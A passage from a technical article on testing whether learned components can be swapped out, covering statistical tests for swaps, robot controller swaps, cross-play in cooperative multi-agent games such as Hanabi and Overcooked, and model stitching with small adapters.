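With b cases lost and c gained, a common approximation is z = (b − c)/√(b + c), here 9/√15 = 2.32, which gives p = 0.020. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test and recommends against the exact one because it misses too many real differences. It prefers the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, giving 0.035 − 0.014 = 0.021 for the robot. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%. The choice matters most for small tests.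 In a medical study of 21 children with a split of 7 to 1, the exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. The seven verdicts that Opus 5 changed in its retest must have split 4 to 3, which gives p = 1. A swap that broke 20 cases and repaired 20 others would also give p = 1, but anyone who relied on the 20 broken cases would notice. The results should therefore include both the number of cases broken and the number repaired.

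A high p-value doesn't mean the donor passed, either. Passing means the drop is smaller than ε, so the engineer needs a range of plausible drops. For the table above, a rough 95% interval runs from 2 to 16 points. The donor probably caused a drop, but with ε at 5 points, that drop could be smaller or larger than ε. Even if the donor had lost four cases and gained three, the interval would have reached 6 points, so 100 cases would still be too few to establish a pass.

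If ten independent donors that make no difference are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which model ranked higher needed both paired comparisons and a correction for the number of comparisons. Running more cases is no substitute for testing more donors, because a thousand grasps with one donor give a precise result for that donor but little evidence about the next one that training will produce.

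### How far donor quality alone can move the result

The controllers of the peg-in-hole robot trained separately, so they could not develop private codes. Qin and colleagues replaced one phase's controller at a time, in every combination of the four training runs (called A to D here). They also tested each of the 16 controllers by letting it control the robot alone for whole attempts. The reaching controller from run D succeeded in 88% of attempts, and none of the other 15 did better than 32%.

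The table gives success rates for every swap of the reaching controller. The other three controllers in each row come from the same run.

| Other controllers | Reaching from A | Reaching from B | Reaching from C | Reaching from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 19% | 29% | 48% | 74% |
| Run B | 13% | 16% | 28% | 68% |
| Run C | 0% | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| Run D | 12% | 17% | 40% | 71% |
| Column mean | 11.0% | 17.5% | 36.8% | 72.5% |
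| Reaching controller alone | 3% | 5% | 27% | 88% |

The column means rise with the stand-alone scores, and the four reaching controllers rank in the same order in every row. Installing D's controller raised the other systems' scores by 46 to 55 points. Replacing it in D with another system's controller lowered D's score by 31 to 59 points. Donor quality alone can therefore lower a system's score by 59 points.

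The average over all the swaps hides this because gains and losses cancel. A test for an average change gives p = 0.90, so reporting only the average would suggest that the choice of reaching controller hardly matters. The choice of controller did matter much less for the other three phases, where the column means differed by at most 15.7 points, compared with 61.5 for reaching.

Each controller came from a different run, so some other difference between the runs might have explained the pattern. The researchers therefore blended the parameters of D's reaching controller with those of each of the others, in steps of a tenth. Many of the blends hardly worked. Over the 33 points tested, the full system's success had a correlation of 0.94 with the blended controller's stand-alone score.

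However, the stand-alone test did not measure how well a controller did its own job. One "reaching" controller put the peg in the hole by itself 88% of the time, so it could do much more than reach. Every system that included it in the single-swap tables scored between 55% and 83%, so handing over to the other controllers seems to have caused some failures.

A swap's effect also depends on the component's position in the sequence. On the door task, one grasping controller succeeded 73.3% of the time alone, and installing it in a system that always failed raised that system's success rate to 83.3%. Installing a placing controller that scored 80% alone left the same system at zero, because each attempt had already failed before that controller took over. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the difference between the two swaps is far too large to be chance.

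Comparing the controllers' outputs would be faster than running every combination, but it did not identify the unusually good reaching controller, which came from D. Qin and colleagues measured how far each controller's motor commands were from those of its counterparts, expecting that an unusually good one might stand out. D's ranked third of the four reaching controllers, and the most distinctive was A's, which succeeded 3% of the time. Other measures, such as smoothness of movement and path length, did not single out D's controller either. Distance would also be a poor measure of private codes, since an offset of only 2 cm is enough to make the arm miss.

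Stand-alone scores were a better shortcut. The researchers tested how well they predicted whether each of 48 possible single-controller updates would improve the system. A rule based on stand-alone scores was right 75% of the time, as was a rule based on testing the full system. Full testing did no better because both rules allowed a drop of up to 5 points, while the correct answers were defined by counting any drop as a failure. With 30 attempts per test rather than 100, full testing had appeared far better, at 87.5% against 64.6%, because the scores were coarser and few drops fell within the tolerance. Neither shortcut would be safe for jointly trained components, since a controller's score alone does not measure how well it fits a partner's code.

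### Swapping several components at once

A test that replaces two components at once needs at least one other component to hold fixed, because replacing both parts of a two-part robot gives a different robot. Suppose the robot also has a planner that chooses which object to fetch, and the engineers have a new camera module and a new controller. Below are two possible sets of results, in percent.

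| Installed with the original planner | Shared private code | Hidden compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Both originals | 90 | 90 |
| New camera module, old controller | 40 | 88 |
| Old camera module, new controller | 42 | 89 |
| Both new | 88 | 45 |

If the camera module and controller share a private code, swapping either one alone fails, but swapping both together succeeds. In the terms of the previous section, this is a large positive interaction contrast. The engineers should then treat the pair as one component with an interface to the planner.

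In the last column, each single swap passes but the double swap fails, because each original part made up for a weakness in the other part's replacement. The new camera module may misplace the object by up to a centimetre, which the old controller can handle because it moves the robot's fingers around until they touch the object. The new controller may close the grip exactly where it is told, which works with the accurate old camera module. An engineer who approved both parts separately would ship a robot that fails more than half the time. After installing one new part, the engineer has to test the next on the updated robot, not the original.

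The first pattern is evidence of a private code only if the original system worked. Chen and colleagues found that when GPT-4o mini filled both roles in their table task, no change to a single role improved the score. Changing both roles to the Claude and Gemini pair from the previous section gave a perfect score without any joint training. The original pair had failed at both steps, so fixing one was not enough.

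Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With k versions of each of n components, there are kⁿ systems, including the unmixed ones. The four phases and four runs of the peg-in-hole robot give 4⁴ = 256 systems, and ten components with three versions each give 59,049. Starting from one working system, there are only n(k − 1) single swaps and n(n − 1)(k − 1)²/2 double swaps, or 20 and 180 in the larger example. Pairs that exchange data directly are a sensible place to start, though pair tests can still miss a group of three components that works only as a whole.

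Qin and colleagues ran every mixture for some pairs of runs. Runs B and D can combine in 16 ways, since each of the four phases can come from either run. The eight systems with D's reaching controller averaged 70.5%, and the eight without it averaged 18.1%. That one component accounted for most of the difference, so there was little need to look for groups of components.

### The assumption that a better component never hurts the others

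A designer who has to choose a language model for each role in a system faces the same number of combinations. Ten models and six roles give a million. The search method of Chen and colleagues improves one role at a time, and they prove that a single pass through the roles finds the best combination for the training tasks. The proof needs several assumptions. One, mentioned earlier, is that the ranking of models for a role doesn't depend on the models in other roles. Another is that a better model in one role never makes another role's performance worse. If pᵢ(k) is the performance of role i when model k fills it, and pⱼ(k) is the performance of role j with that same choice for role i, then

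pᵢ(k) > pᵢ(k′) implies pⱼ(k) ≥ pⱼ(k′)

for every other role j, on every task, whatever models fill the remaining roles.

Chen and colleagues allow for exceptions here too. Their method still found the perfect combination for the table task after trying 10 of the 25 possibilities, and it beat the best single model by 5 to 70 percentage points on six tasks. These results are good evidence for the method, but a search can succeed often even where the assumption fails.

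The assumption is a reasonable starting point for separately trained models that exchange ordinary text. For example, a question copied correctly from a table should be easier to answer than one copied wrongly. The peg-in-hole results fit the related assumption about rankings, since the reaching controllers came out in the same order in all four systems.

It can fail, as one of Chen and colleagues' own examples shows. Three models in a debate system proposed the answers 8, 3 and −18 to a factual question, and three copies of GPT-4o then settled on 3, which was correct. When GPT-4o also supplied all the proposals, each was 8, and the debaters never found the mistake. A proposer's value in this system depends partly on whether it differs from the others, so no ranking of proposers can hold for every set of partners.

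Wu and colleagues constructed a starker case, in which two classifiers make opposite errors and a third model uses their disagreements to get every answer right. Replacing one classifier with an error-free version makes the third model worse, even after retraining, because the errors carried information it needed. In a practical system, their more accurate depth model also led to worse car detection.

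Joint training further weakens the case for assuming that better input never hurts, because a controller can come to rely on the errors in the reports it receives. The true-answer donor tests this assumption directly: if correct input reliably lowers the performance of even one other component, the assumption is false for that system. A pass is less conclusive, because a controller that works with perfect reports may still do badly with a donor that is better than the original but still imperfect.

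## Cross-play: exchanging partners between training runs

Swap tests are routine in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers train several agents to do a task together. Each agent has its own observations and chooses its own actions, but training adjusts their behaviour to raise a shared reward. Each agent is a component, and its interface is whatever its partner can observe of its actions. Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs, while self-play keeps the original partners together.

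### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two players who cannot communicate. Each player picks one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both players pick the same lever, they earn its points. Otherwise they earn nothing.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 in every game. Chance decides which lever it is. An agent from another run has also settled on one of the nine, so the two agree with probability

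9 × (1/9)² = 1/9,

and their expected score is about 0.11. They would do far better by always choosing the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that differs from all the others. But training a pair on its own score won't lead there, because the pair can earn more with any of the nine.

With S training runs, the swap matrix has S rows for player 1 and S columns for player 2, and the original pairs lie on its diagonal:

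mean self-play = (1/S) · Σᵢ Jii

mean cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jij

gap = mean self-play − mean cross-play.

With two runs, the gap is D/2, half the interaction contrast. In the lever game, the expected gap is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, but there is a one-in-nine chance that any two runs will show no gap.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks, one per colour, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so a team benefits from attaching extra meanings to them.

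Hu and colleagues trained 12 teams with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Every pairing played 10,000 games. The base method, SAD, was the strongest form of reinforcement learning for Hanabi at the time. AUX also trains an agent to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. Other-Play is the paper's own addition.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
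|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. In one mixed pair of SAD agents, one agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

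Other-Play makes such conventions useless during training. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as any of the 120 reorderings of Hanabi's colours. In each training game, each agent receives its own random reordering, so one agent's blue may be its partner's red. A rule such as "blue means play your first card" then usually fails, while rules based on rank still work. If π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' strategies and φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, training maximises

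E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))].

The relabelling applies to only one of the two agents, so it doesn't cancel as the recoding did in the robot example. Other-Play therefore trains a team on its average cross-play score with relabelled copies of itself. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that favours one of the nine now scores 1/9 on average, and one that chooses the 0.9 lever scores 0.9. Agents therefore learn to choose the 0.9 lever.

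The prediction task reduced the gap more than Other-Play alone did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on grounded information. It resembles the penalty for position error in the robot's training, because both tie what a component learns to facts that are the same in every run.

Other-Play does not remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent in the experiment used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are reordered.

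Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper limit of Other-Play in a game with two levers and two rounds. Matching earns 1 point, a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. Under Other-Play, the agents can only choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule earns half a point per game on average, so Other-Play ranks them equally. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they lose half a point on average. In the experiments, some Other-Play runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch. They suggest that the gap of more than 8 points for SAD with Other-Play may therefore come from a flaw in the method that better optimisation would not remove.

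The researcher also has to know the game's symmetries in advance, and Other-Play has no basis for choosing between options when all of them are symmetric. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, it could average no more than 0.1 points. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this case by letting agents see what their partners are attending to.

Another way to close the gap is to reward agents for behaving more randomly during training, called entropy regularisation. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for agents that store their strategy as a table, a large enough reward makes every run converge to the same strategies, so cross-play equals self-play. The reward lowers self-play scores, but agents can often recover the loss by always taking their most probable action after training.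 With neural networks, the method set a new record for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on an ordinary training setting.

### Unfamiliar situations and free-riding

Two agents from different training runs can fail together simply because the situation is unfamiliar. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, an odd number always means one animal and an even number the other, so the two don't need to agree on a code. Agents from different runs still failed together, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

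The researchers then examined Overcooked, a popular coordination test in which two cooks who can see the whole kitchen prepare and deliver soup. They trained ten teams in the ordinary way and ten with augmented starts. For the augmented teams, they repeatedly played all the pairings, saved every tenth state, and started later training games from the saved states. Each agent continued from there with its usual partner, so it practised in situations that unfamiliar partners produce without ever training with them.

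| Kitchen | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes largely from unfamiliar situations and that the game is a poor test of coordination. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where augmented starts removed almost 90% of the gap. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled, but self-play improved too, and 60% of the gap remained. That kitchen probably has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap may come from a real conflict between conventions. All ten runs also drew their saved states from a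 shared pool, which may have made the runs more alike.

They then built kitchens that do require communication. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to prepare, and wrong deliveries lose points. Self-play teams signalled the recipe with arbitrary moves, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with partners from other training runs. Augmented starts raised the cross-play score only to −17. In another kitchen, where a cook can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it, augmented starts raised cross-play from 36 to 112, against about 170 in self-play. The same check would suit the robot. Each controller would practise with its own camera module from the positions that swaps lead to, and the engineers would then repeat the swaps. Any part of the gap that disappeared would not have been due to a private code.

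A gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be small because the teams play poorly in both. In the kitchen with the hidden recipe, Gessler and colleagues also tried a method that trains one agent against a varied population of partners. Its teams scored 64 in self-play and 46 in cross-play. The gap is small mainly because the self-play score was already low, so a report of the gap should include both scores.

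Free-riding can also make cross-play fail. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked in which each agent pays for its own movements. In every ordinary training run, one agent learned to stand aside while its partner cooked. When two idle agents from different runs were paired, neither cooked. The swap matrix looked like a checkerboard, with success depending on which roles the two agents had learned. If player 1 does the work in run 1 and player 2 does it in run 2, one of the two mixed pairs has two workers and the other has none. The mean cross-play score hides this difference, so it helps to look at individual cells as well.

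### Another random seed as a stand-in for a stranger

Two runs of the same program share their code, network design and settings, so their agents may agree where an agent built by someone else would differ. Treutlein and colleagues argue that the teams in such tests should share only the high-level idea of a training method, not its code, parameters or random seeds.

Hu and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. Among their agents trained with SAD and Other-Play, those with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly across seeds, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. They also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with partners that differed from it only in random seed. With people, it averaged 9.15, and 85% of its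 games ended early because the team ran out of lives. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and lost 45% of its games this way. The players were not experts, so part of both drops may reflect their skill. But that doesn't explain the difference between the agents, which faced the same 20 decks. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of them and worse on three.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared partners from other seeds with partners from other implementations. They used Other-Play to train agents on Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as the network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. Training each with eight seeds gave 176 policies, each a trained strategy for the whole team. They discarded 11 implementations with self-play scores below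 5 so that incompetent agents would not look like incompatible ones.

For the remaining 11, the mean cross-play score was 4.89 within implementations (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across them (4.75 to 4.94). If the two means are treated as independent, the true difference could be about 0.3 points in either direction, or roughly 6% of the score. This is encouraging for anyone who can vary only the seed.

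Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. That method, Other-Play, is designed to remove arbitrary conventions, so the result may not hold for ordinary joint training. One research team produced all the implementations by varying selected details of a single method. Implementations from separate companies would probably differ in more ways, including how each company understood the method's description.

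They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a few seeds can give a misleading mean. Three of the eight seeds in one implementation were much weaker than the rest. In a full matrix, each weak seed affects a whole row and column, so the cells are not independent measurements. To calculate valid intervals, Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per implementation.

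### Driving agents with no measurable gap

Joint training does not always produce a gap. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another through self-play in a simulator built from the second city's map. Each car earned a reward for reaching its goal and lost points for collisions and leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the policy from drifting from the original imitation policy.

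They repeated the adaptation with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at several stages of training. For the move from Boston to Singapore, average cross-play success was within 0.3 percentage points of self-play at all 19 stages. For two other moves between cities, the difference never exceeded 0.5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pass to the shared starting policy and the penalty for drifting from it. This is plausible, since human drivers have already settled most of the arbitrary choices. Running the same cross-play on agents that learned from scratch would test this directly. Those agents reached 99% success in self-play but drove less like people. The pass is also weaker evidence of replaceability because all five donors started from the same policy.

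Cross-play cannot detect a convention that every run shares. Wang and colleagues also tested the agents among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, and the success rate fell. They suggest that the agents had learned to merge and give way on the assumption that others would respond in kind. But a replayed car cannot respond, so an agent that relied on ordinary courtesy would also do worse. The result shows that the agents depended on their partners in a way the cross-play scores had not revealed, but it doesn't show that the agents had a private convention.

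### Language models that did not train together

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models at Hanabi and then combined two of them in mixed teams. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Including Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only one turn in five. Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that language models differ from earlier agents, whose scores collapse with unfamiliar partners.

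The comparison shows that models from two developers can play together without practice. They probably already share a good deal, including English and whatever their training data contained about Hanabi. An intermediate score would also be expected if the models differed in skill but not in conventions, as in the swap matrix where one pair was merely weaker. But the models had not trained together for the game, so their own-team scores are not self-play scores like those in the Hanabi table above, and the mixed teams had no co-adaptation to lose. The result therefore gives little indication of what would happen if someone trained two language models together for a long time and then replaced one. Teams that score 11 to 15 out of 25 may also have few elaborate conventions to break.

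Language models can fail to coordinate even in very simple games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off for Bob, who must guess the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a score of 5. Without an agreed code, guessing from the light scores zero on average, but many models still used it. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each argued that its choice was the natural one. Mixed pairs scored well below 5.

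More capable models did not reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. The models also had no stable convention of their own. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it paid to reveal the animal in about 5% of games, down from 75%, and otherwise always switched the light on.

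Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that played both roles. This is closer to joint training because one process produces both partners. The programs did well with their own counterparts but clearly worse with counterparts from other programs, even when the same model had written both programs. A gap can therefore arise without jointly training the models.

Shared labels sometimes prevented the problem. In one small card game, the programs achieved nearly perfect cross-play because they all matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. In a variant of the lever game, labels made the problem worse. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while all six written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow.

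Qu and colleagues trained language models together in pairs that solved school mathematics problems by debate, then tested mixed pairs of models of different sizes. Their method trains each agent against a partner that an adversary makes somewhat worse. The share of problems that both models in a mixed pair solved was 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. This result compares two training methods, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy either kind of pair lost when partners were swapped.

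## Model stitching: replacement through a small trained adapter

Swap tests and cross-play measure drop-in replacement, so a camera module that reports accurate positions in a private code fails them as badly as one that reports random numbers. Model stitching can usually tell these two cases apart. The experimenter freezes the donor and the receiver and trains only a small layer inserted between them. If the score recovers, the donor's output probably contained the information the receiver needed, but in a code the receiver couldn't use.

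### The stitched network and its penalty

Most stitching experiments cut ordinary neural networks in two and treat the halves as components. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give a definition that later work largely follows. Let A be the receiving network and A>ℓ the part of it that comes after layer ℓ. Let r be the first part of another network, the donor. With an adapter s between them, the stitched network is

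A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r,

where data pass from right to left. If S is the family of allowed adapters and L is a loss such as the error rate, then

stitching penalty = min over s in S of L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A).

A positive penalty means that the stitched network does worse than the original receiver, and a penalty of zero or less means that the donor works at least as well as the receiver's own first layers did. (Bansal and colleagues write "non-negative" for the second case, apparently by mistake, since a higher loss makes the penalty positive.) If the robot fails 10% of its grasps with its own camera module and 12% with a donor and adapter, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

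Experimenters train the adapter on one set of examples, then estimate the loss on another. Training may not find the best adapter, in which case the measured penalty is too high. The penalty also depends on direction, so network B's first half may work well in A even if A's first half works badly in B.

### Why the adapter must be weak

A large adapter could do the donor's work itself. If the donor camera module only passed on the raw image, a vision network used as the adapter could learn to find the object and reduce the penalty to zero.

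For image networks, the usual adapter is a 1×1 convolution. The intermediate results in these networks are grids with a list of numbers at each position. A 1×1 convolution applies the same linear map to every list, so it cannot move information from one part of the image to another. If the lists have 64 numbers in both the adapter's input and its output, the adapter has 4,096 weights, whereas the ResNet-18 networks in many of these experiments have about 11 million.

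To check that their adapters were weak enough, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers, so the adapter alone could not make up for the missing training. When they instead retrained all the receiver's layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one.

### A ladder of adapters

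An experimenter can start with no adapter, then try increasingly strong ones until the score recovers. The table shows what each kind of adapter could correct in the robot, and what its success would suggest if all the weaker kinds had failed.

| Adapter | A difference it could correct | What the first success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | Donor and receiver already share a code |
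| Reordering | Two axes swapped | The same quantities in a different order |
| Rotation | Axes that follow a tilted camera | The same geometry, described along different axes |
| Affine map (a linear map plus a shift) | Centimetres for metres, or a different origin | A private code that is linear |
| Small nonlinear network | Angles and a distance instead of coordinates | A more complicated code, or an adapter that did part of the job |
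| None, with the receiver retrained | A missing signal that the controller can learn to do without | Possibly different content |

Every reordering is a rotation or a mirror image, both of which are affine maps, and a suitable nonlinear network can reproduce any affine map. The best achievable penalty therefore cannot rise as the adapter gets stronger, so if the measured penalty rises, training has failed.

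Networks with a common origin may need no adapter. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports stitching together two saved versions of the same language model, from before and after post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Every combination of lower layers from one and upper layers from the other produced fluent text. The shared starting point made a pass likely, as with the driving agents in cross-play. A join at the very bottom or top reproduced the corresponding parent model, which was a useful check of the software.

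Reordering units is rarely enough for networks with different starting weights. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, cite earlier evidence that the units of two such networks do not match one to one. In their experiments, the best rotation did as well as the best general linear map at later layers. Both maps can be computed exactly. If the rows of matrices P and Q hold the two networks' activations (their intermediate numbers) for the same inputs, the linear map that brings P closest to Q is P⁺Q, where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. The best rotation or reflection is UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of PᵀQ.

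### The first results: trained networks usually stitch

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to find out whether two networks with different parameters capture different visual information or the same information in different forms. They kept the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and replaced its first layers with those of three other networks. One of these had trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on both. The stitching layer connecting the two parts was a bank of linear filters trained on ImageNet.

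Without an adapter, the error rate was above 99%, about the same as guessing. The table gives the error rates with one.

| Join after | ImageNet donor | Mixed donor | Places donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

A linear adapter therefore removed nearly all the damage at the early layers. At layer 5, the penalty was 7 points for the ImageNet donor and 22 points for the places donor. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to their task. A network that learned to recognise kitchens and beaches may well have discarded details that AlexNet needs to tell dog breeds apart.

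Bansal and colleagues tested many more pairs. They trained networks from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and joined them at each layer in turn. The error rate rose by at most 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. On ImageNet, they stitched donors that had learned their features from unlabelled images to a network trained on labelled ones, and the error rate rose by at most 5 points.

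Some penalties were negative. The first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. Bansal and colleagues saw this as a form of modularity, because better layers could replace worse ones without retraining the whole network.

Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. Their worst stitch between networks trained from different seeds reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Without an adapter, one of their ten-category combinations had an average cross-entropy loss of 6.99, compared with 2.30 (ln 10) for a network that gives every category the same probability. The unadapted combination was therefore assigning high probability to wrong categories, as would be expected if the two networks encoded information differently.

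Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found the first sign of a problem with stitching. In *Model Stitching*, they trained 16 small image networks and stitched every block of each to every block of the others. A donor layer worked well with almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, however far apart the two were. They had expected success only between layers at similar depths.

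They offered two explanations. Networks might retain much more detail about the image than people usually assume, or the adapter might be "hacking" the receiver by finding unusual activations that still produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared adapters trained on the task with adapters trained to reproduce the receiver's own activations. The task-trained adapters' outputs were typically further from those activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

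### Random noise that stitches

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, set out to show that a successful stitch doesn't mean that two networks represent the same information. In their most striking experiment, they replaced the donor network with synthetic activations. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they drew a random point in activation space and made examples by adding a little noise to it. They then trained an adapter to connect these examples to an ImageNet network.

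The first row below gives the accuracy for each place where the noise entered the network. The other rows are stitches between real networks. "Stylized" is a network that has to rely on shape because it was trained on ImageNet pictures altered so that texture no longer reveals the category.

| Donor → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
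| Noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

From the third block on, random points gave a negative penalty of 20 points or more. The usual interpretation of the penalty would imply that these random points represent photographs better than what the network had learned from photographs.

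In the birdsong experiment, photographs from ten ImageNet categories passed through an ImageNet network into one that recognised ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The adapter between the networks learned to pair each category with a species. When the join was at the final layer, the pairing was correct 88.4% of the time, although the birdsong network identified actual birdsong only 78.0% of the time. All the earlier joins scored below 78.0%.

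Smith and colleagues found the same thing with simpler networks. They stitched a donor trained to classify plain patches of colour to a receiver trained to read greyscale digits. They trained the adapter only on colour patches, with each colour assigned to a digit. Although the patches contained no shapes, the stitched network scored 100% at every join, compared with 99% for the original digit reader on digits.

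In another experiment, they cut a digit-recognition network in two and rejoined the halves with an adapter trained on shifted labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When the cut came later in the network, the rejoined network performed about as well as the original. Yet the first half must have represented 7s and 8s differently, or the original network could not have told them apart.

### Why separated clusters are enough

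Suppose a donor sends messages of n numbers, and its messages for each category form a tight cluster. An affine map can send up to n + 1 cluster centres to any targets, provided the centres are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), as randomly chosen centres almost always are. The adapter can therefore send each cluster to an activation that the receiver classifies as required, whatever the cluster originally stood for. This is why shifting all the labels by one makes no difference.

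The ImageNet network's final layer receives 2,048 numbers and distinguishes 1,000 categories, so an affine map there has more than enough freedom. A 1×1 convolution at an earlier layer has less freedom because it must use the same map at every position. This may partly explain why the noise failed at the first two blocks, although Smith and colleagues suggest that slightly longer training might have helped.

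They tested the explanation by spreading out the clusters. With a digit reader that scored 98% on real digits, noise clusters of radius 0.5 scored 99.7% and clusters of radius 1.0 scored 96.0%. The score fell, as the explanation predicts, but only by 3.7 percentage points.

The "noise" donor in effect sent the correct answer in a random code, because every point came from a cluster that belonged to one category. The true-answer donor from the swap tests also sends the correct answer, but in the contract's code. With the correct answer as input, the stitched network could easily outscore a receiver that has to work from photographs, so the result is less strange than the word "noise" suggests.

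A grasping test with hundreds of object positions is much stronger evidence than a classification test with ten categories, because the adapter can fit only a few arbitrary points. An affine map on three numbers has twelve adjustable parameters, exactly enough to send four points to any four targets. If engineers tested the robot with only four object positions, a donor that sent four arbitrary points could pass. With a fifth position, the adapter has no parameters left to adjust, so an arbitrary code will almost certainly fail.

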